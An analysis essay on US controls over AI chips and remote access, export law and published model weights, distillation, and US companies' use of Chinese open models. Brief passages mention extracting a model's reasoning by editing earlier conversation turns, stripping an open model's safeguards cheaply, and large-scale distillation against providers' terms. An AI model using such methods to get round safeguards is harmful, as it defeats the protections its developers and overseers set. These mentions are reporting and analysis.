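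### The five added countries and the foundry checks

BIS also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, however the data centre will use them, because it sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under US export rules.

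Companies exempted because they have an American headquarters or ultimate parent are still subject to the end-use control. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore receive B200s without a licence if it will use them to serve local banks, but it needs a licence if it will rent a thousand of them to a Chinese developer.

A third part of the rule concerns foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Without checks on foundries, a Chinese company could avoid the controls on Nvidia's products by designing its own AI chip and having a Taiwanese factory make it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) addressed this in the last days of the Biden administration. Foundries and packaging companies must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data centre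 chip unless the bureau trusts the designer or the companies can show that the chip is not controlled.

The November rule leaves fewer ways to rebut the presumption when the designer, or its parent company, is in a country to which AI chip exports need a licence. This gives BIS more oversight of Chinese companies that work through third countries. It could also delay harmless products. For example, a foundry may now struggle to prove that a Singapore start-up's advanced chip is for a car or a phone.

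### One shipment from exporter to developer

Suppose Rowan, an invented Norwegian data centre company, buys 1,000 B200s from an American exporter. Together they have a TPP of 36 million, three times the threshold. The exporter needs a licence before shipping the chips if it knows that Rowan has already agreed to rent them all to Hazel, an invented developer in Hangzhou. The destination alone would not require one.

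Rowan might instead buy the chips to serve a Norwegian bank and start using them to serve Hazel a year later. The exporter would have done nothing wrong, but Rowan would need the licence. Even though the chips never leave their racks, the EAR treat a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country as a transfer.

| Location of the 1,000 chips | Who uses them | Who needs a licence |
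|---|---|---|
| Norway | Hazel, under a contract the exporter knows about | The exporter |
| Norway | A Norwegian bank, then Hazel | Rowan, before it makes the switch |
| Norway | Hazel uses 300 (10.8 million TPP) and the bank uses the rest | Nobody |
| Norway | Hazel, only for product recommendations | Nobody |
| Malaysia | A Malaysian bank | The exporter |
| Malaysia, if Rowan had an American parent | A Malaysian bank | Nobody, but the exporter must file reports |

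Hazel never applies for a licence itself. If it manages to train a model on the chips, the rule does not stop it from copying the weights to Hangzhou. BIS once claimed jurisdiction over some weights that foreign companies trained on American chips, but that claim ended when the Diffusion Rule did.

Rowan could not avoid the control by buying servers from a Taiwanese manufacturer. The EAR often does not cover foreign goods with only a small share of controlled American content, but Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption does not apply here.

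Operators that were already supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat is less direct than a fine, but an operator that can't buy Nvidia's next chips will lose customers. Many of them had relied on the advisory opinions. Morrison Foerster thinks BIS's current position on the legality of their earlier deployments is open to challenge.

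### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Large numbers of restricted chips have reached China despite the controls. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis's data shows more than 1.5 gigawatts of them. At roughly 2 kilowatts a chip, including cooling and other equipment, that would be about 750,000 chips, two and a half times as many as Commerce agreed to authorise for Qatar. Because the estimate comes from the firm's own data, it could be wrong by a wide margin.

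The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a company that American policymakers are scrutinising. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange $12 billion in chip deals with Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. These claims come from press reports, not court findings.

Smuggled chips are expensive. Ten days before the rule took effect, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported a black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of B300s, a newer chip than the B200. By then, Nvidia had begun requiring its cloud partners to keep at least 51% of their business outside China, so renting was already getting harder.

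The rule may have pushed some chips into the grey market. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that thousands of B300s went on sale afterwards. A vendor called GPU Mart credited the rule for a surge in sales, and a vendor in Shenzhen said he also sells to Russians and Iranians. Vendors have a reason to exaggerate demand. But if data centres that lost Chinese tenants are selling their hardware, some of it will probably end up in China, where no operator can cut off the user.

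There are clearer signs that renting has become harder. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to reports that Asian data centres are looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, and that the hourly price of renting a B300 fell 7% from the end of October, to $7.19. A sudden loss of Chinese customers would lower prices, though they can also fall for other reasons.

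### Slower releases and continued progress

Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the company expects the interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. A lag of a few months behind the American laboratories could then grow with each release. The forecast comes from unnamed sources and assumes a complete loss of access, but Moonshot may still find licensed or smaller suppliers.

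Z.ai, another Chinese developer, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. It missed that date partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, so the chip rule can't fully explain the original delay. One source said the rule could now push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes both pressures, and their overlap will make it difficult to tell how much of any slowdown the chip rule causes.

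Chinese developers have made rapid progress despite four years of controls. On 23 November, four days after the rule took effect, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If that is right, Z.ai has already recovered part of what it lost by delaying the larger model. Chinese companies also made most of the best open-weight models in 2026, and Epoch AI estimated that open models were only about four months behind closed ones early in the year.

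Critics of the controls can fairly conclude that a shortage of chips has not kept China far from the frontier, and that it gives Chinese companies a reason to develop their own chips and more efficient methods. But Chinese laboratories made this progress while they could rent American chips abroad and buy smuggled ones, so it is weak evidence of what they could do without either. Moonshot's reported forecast suggests that rented chips mattered a great deal.

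The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers by months rather than years. That delay can be useful if defenders fix software flaws before a strong open-weight model appears, but it is much less useful if the aim is to keep a capability out of China permanently.

### Enforcement by BIS

An inspector who visits a data centre can count the chips but can't see who is using them over the internet. To find out, BIS needs the operator's contracts and usage records, and even these may list only an intermediary. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, on behalf of Alibaba. The rule covers such indirect access, but someone still has to discover it. Malaysia plans to alert its data centres to companies on US blacklists, which should help more than occasional visits by American officials.

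BIS will also have many more applications to process. It estimated that the January policy on the H200 would add only about 100 applications a year. Now it has to review shipments to five large markets and applications from existing operators before the February deadline, while giving priority to consortia in the American AI Exports Program. If BIS is slow, exporters will press for quick approvals, and officials will have less time to check who owns a customer.

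The agency's standing may also be a problem. Its announcement credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, and Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that before. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help Commerce answer its critics. Operators with questions about linked data centres or recommender systems will have to ask BIS, which may hesitate to interpret a rule that other officials wrote.

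### The bills before Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access to chips, as well as the chips themselves. This would close at least one gap in the November rule, which applies to overseas data centres and so seems not to cover a Chinese developer that rents B200s in Virginia. The bill would also give BIS clearer authority over operators that bought their chips before November and began serving Chinese customers then. Nanos and colleagues expect more legislation on chips, including this bill.

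Lawmakers could also put stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year and often includes proposals that would struggle to pass on their own. BIS can already tighten chip controls by rule, as it did in November, but it can also loosen them by rule, as it did for the H200 in January. A limit in a statute would prevent BIS from loosening them.

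## Published model weights and the limits of export law

No statute can recall a model once its developer has published the weights, although Congress could stop BIS from loosening its limits on chips. Anyone with a one-gigabit connection can copy a one-terabyte file in a little over two hours and then pass it on. When Commerce restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic could comply by switching the model off, but the developer of an open-weight model facing the same restriction could only take down its own copy.

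Just Security points out that US export rules were designed for separate transfers of information between known parties, whereas a model can produce controlled technical information on demand. If the model runs on the user's own machine, no outsider sees the question or the answer.

### The exclusion for published information

US export law mostly leaves open weights alone. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified software or technology from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) once someone makes it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. End-use controls and is-informed letters then do not apply, because they cover only items subject to the EAR. The Diffusion Rule also left open-weight models uncontrolled, and China's draft has a similar exclusion for models already released.

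Suppose an American developer has trained Aspen, an invented model, and that its weights count as software or technology.

| What the developer does | Are the weights subject to the EAR? |
|---|---|
| Sends the file to a bank in Toronto before release | Yes |
| Lets approved applicants download it and forbids them to share it | Yes |
| Posts it on a public website for anyone to copy and share | No |
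| Retrains the published model for a foreign customer and keeps the new version private | Yes, for the new version |

Even where the answer is yes, the developer would probably need a licence only because of the recipient, the end use or a letter from BIS.

Many open-weight models come with conditions, some of which can affect whether the weights count as published. A ban on military use limits what people may do with Aspen but not whom they may give it to, so the weights would probably still count as published. A rule that users must ask before sharing the weights would probably keep them under the EAR.

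Just before publication, Commerce could tell the developer that it needs a licence to post Aspen. Unpublished weights are still subject to the EAR, but the developer could reply that the regulations list posting as a way to take an item outside them. BIS could avoid that argument by changing the exclusion for published items. It already controls some published encryption software and published files that are ready to load into a machine that makes a gun. The gun files are the closer comparison, because people use them mainly to run a machine. But an exception for weights would raise a constitutional question that the courts nearly settled in the 1990s.

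### Bernstein and Junger

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, whose source code took up fewer than four printed pages. He wanted to share it with other scientists, but the State Department told him it was a munition and he needed a licence to export it. Officials feared that encryption would hide the messages of foreign armies and terrorists from American intelligence. In December 1996, President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which kept the licence requirement and treated posting code online as an export.

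The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that programmers read source code, and that cryptographers use it to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code is different because it can control a computer. She replied that speech remains protected even when it also has a function.

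The licence requirement was therefore a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which courts rarely allow. Fletcher found that officials had almost unlimited discretion, that they could delay a decision indefinitely by referring it to the President, and that a rejected applicant could not go to court. She called the holding narrow and gave no opinion on object code, the form that machines run. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented because most people who obtain encryption code want to hide their messages, not study the code.

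Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that he could freely export a printed textbook chapter containing code, but might need a licence to export the same chapter electronically. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

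The Sixth Circuit gave the government more latitude than Fletcher had. It would consider the code's function when judging the regulation, and it accepted that national security can outweigh free speech. But officials would have to show that the harm was real and that the control would reduce it "in a direct and material way". The court did not decide whether they had shown this, because Commerce had changed its rules that January.

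The new rules let people post freely available encryption source code without a licence if they notified the government. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the Ninth Circuit had by then withdrawn its opinion to rehear the case, and it sent the case back to the trial court in April 2000. Bernstein argued that even the looser rules were too burdensome, but that challenge failed in 2003.

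The ruling most favourable to developers is therefore not binding, even in California, where several of the largest AI laboratories are based. Junger's case is still a precedent, but only in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

### Whether weights are speech

People who argue that weights are speech start from the idea that publishing them communicates scientific results. Other researchers can examine the file, test the developer's claims and build on the work. Few people can read a trillion numbers directly, just as few can read a score by Schoenberg, but specialists have tools for studying what the numbers do. If software lost its protection as speech simply because it performs a function, as the government argued against Bernstein, officials could also require licenses for much ordinary software.

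The opposing argument relies on Fletcher's reason for protecting source code, which is that people write it for other people to read. A training process, not a person, produces weights, and almost everyone who downloads them wants to run the model. In that respect they are much closer to object code, on which she gave no opinion. A developer can also publish a paper on how Aspen works, along with its training code, without releasing the weights.

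The second argument seems stronger for the weights themselves, though a court could easily disagree. The paper and the training code have a much better claim to protection. If a court did treat weights as speech, it would apply the test from Junger's case. Commerce would then struggle to show that restricting Aspen reduces a danger if a Chinese model with the same abilities is free to download, but it would have a much better case if Aspen were clearly ahead of every other open model.

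Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, concludes that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway. That is sensible for a government that wants its rules to survive in court. The two encryption cases, and the Supreme Court decisions behind them, suggest what such a system would need:

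- Published criteria, so that officials could not refuse a licence merely because they disliked the developer.
- A short, fixed deadline, after which the developer could publish.
- A quick decision by a court if officials refused.
- Probably a duty on the government to go to court itself and prove the danger.

BIS could not simply use its existing licensing system, because ECRA exempts most of its decisions from the usual court challenges. The unpublished framework for closed models would fare even worse on the first point. These protections would also weaken security, because testers might miss a dangerous ability before the deadline and nobody could undo the release. A judge could extend the deadline in an emergency, since the Supreme Court has left room for prior restraints where publication would cause direct and immediate harm to the country, but that exception is very narrow. In 1979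 a court blocked a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

### Controls before and around publication

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights. It argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

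Before model weights are published, current law limits chip exports and allows BIS to require a licence to send the weights to a military intelligence agency.

After a model's weights are published, people still need chips to run it. A one-terabyte model needs at least eight H200s to hold its weights in memory, and a service with millions of users might need thousands. Limits on large shipments can therefore restrict a national service much more easily than a single user.

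The EAR also restrict what Americans may do for certain foreign military and intelligence bodies, even when the item involved is not controlled. An American engineer could need a licence to help Chinese military intelligence adapt Aspen, even though the agency could download the model for free.

These controls are most useful against organisations that need a lot of computing power or expert help. They would do little to stop a criminal group that can rent one server.

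### Distillation

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, can move a closed model's abilities into an open one without anyone stealing its weights. Companies often do this with their own models to make a smaller, cheaper version. When a competitor does it against the provider's terms, it gets some of the benefit of the original research without paying for it. If the competitor then publishes its model, everyone else gets that benefit too.

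In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, warned about this practice in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They called distillation a legitimate technique in general, but accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They also said the Chinese government was probably aware of it, and that distillation was central to the companies' strategy.

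China's Commerce Ministry credits long-term research and investment instead, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Both explanations are probably partly right. Ten billion tokens would be less than a thousandth of the 17 trillion in the earlier example of a large training run, so most of the training data must come from elsewhere. But good answers to hard questions can improve a model far more than the same amount of ordinary text, especially late in training. The reported delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 suggests that losing access to these answers slows development.

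American companies have done more about distillation than the government has. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, reports that Anthropic added several safeguards in October, including one that stops users from editing earlier parts of a conversation to extract the model's reasoning. By mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese developer for distillation on the Entity List, its list of restricted foreign parties. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, was on the list for other reasons. The listing restricts what Americans can export to the company, but it doesn't stop Z.ai from publishing models or Americans from downloading them.

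The government finds ordinary theft easier to punish than distillation. In October it imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies linked to a former Google engineer accused of stealing intellectual property (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026). In distillation, the American company itself sends the answers to a customer. The customer may have lied about its identity or broken its contract, but identifying a stolen secret is harder.

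### The House chairs' report

On 20 November, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They found that companies already use these models widely because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best closed ones, though this use is hard to track. American developers offer nothing comparable at the same price.

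Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, are examples of US companies that use Chinese AI models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day and to summarise roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls. Anysphere built its Composer 2 product on Moonshot's Kimi, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*.

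DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. That is a small sum for a company of its size, so the count is weak evidence of how much DoorDash depends on them. Its estimate that replacing one model, which is part of a larger system, could take six months is better evidence. Airbnb says that it relies overwhelmingly on American models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation in the parts of the report it reviewed that Airbnb, DoorDash or Cursor had broken the law.

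The chairs compare the trend to Huawei, whose cheap network equipment spread among small American carriers despite an official warning in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace equipment from Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE. Models may be harder to find than equipment, because companies can rename them and build them into other products. But replacing a model doesn't require removing hardware from cell towers, and a company that runs Qwen on its own servers can keep using it even if Alibaba stops publishing new versions.

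*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports 12 recommendations. The chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also propose an American open-weight initiative, systematic tests of Chinese models and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Without this list, a federal contractor might not know that its coding tool was built on Kimi.

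The government already has a narrower ban. In an order dated late July and made public on 19 October, the Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' products developed with them (ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026)). One of the department's concerns is that DeepSeek's servers are in China. That is a good reason to avoid DeepSeek's app, but a weaker reason to avoid a copy of its model on American servers. The House chairs accept that hosting models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

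China's Commerce Ministry called the order discriminatory and accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security. The complaint would be stronger if the order covered private companies. Governments, including China's, routinely refuse to run foreign software in their own offices.

### Security, competition and independence

The security case for restricting open weights has strengthened. The two chairs cite a September report by an American developer that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. NIST called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. Anyone can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The chairs also cite public reports that an attacker who broke into several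 large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

A ban on Chinese models in federal contracts would not have stopped that attacker. Such a ban addresses the danger that a model has hidden flaws or loyalties that ordinary tests miss, which matters much more in a power station than in a restaurant delivery app. Restricting what American developers publish would not have stopped the attack either, since the model was Chinese. In remarks reposted by Slashdot, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC that procurement bans were possible but that banning China's open-source models was ultimately impossible. An import ban could also conflict with the legal protection for informational materials.

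The most obvious argument on the other side is competition, because an open model gives customers of the leading American laboratories an alternative when prices rise. Researchers can also inspect open weights without asking permission, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's. Open models help cyber defenders too. A hospital that runs one on its own machines can look for flaws in its software without sending the code to anyone. In July, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) said it was examining whether American companies and cyber defenders had to choose between expensive or restricted American models and cheap Chinese ones.

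The June order against Anthropic made the argument for independence more persuasive. Lawfare reports that the next day, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised it as a model without borders. A day after that, Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model, built on Qwen. The order didn't cause these projects, which must already have been under way, but it gave their developers a strong selling point.

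This independence is limited, because a city can keep the Qwen model it has but depends on Alibaba for a better one. China's draft controls would require a licence for new releases. The House chairs add that some new model licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. A city that wants to be independent would do better to build software that can switch between models from several countries.

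A ban on Chinese models in defence systems and critical infrastructure is justified, provided contractors can find out which models their products contain. A general ban on private use would be very hard to enforce and would raise costs for companies such as Airbnb, while attackers could still use the models. Just Security takes a similar view of export controls more broadly, arguing that they may gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI.

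A better American open-weight model would reduce the demand for Chinese ones without a ban. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports on legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. But attackers could also use a strong American model, so the government would have to decide how capable a model to help publish. Congress could fund the model on the condition that it was tested before release. That would avoid most of the constitutional problems of a licence, although developers that didn't take the money could still publish without the tests.
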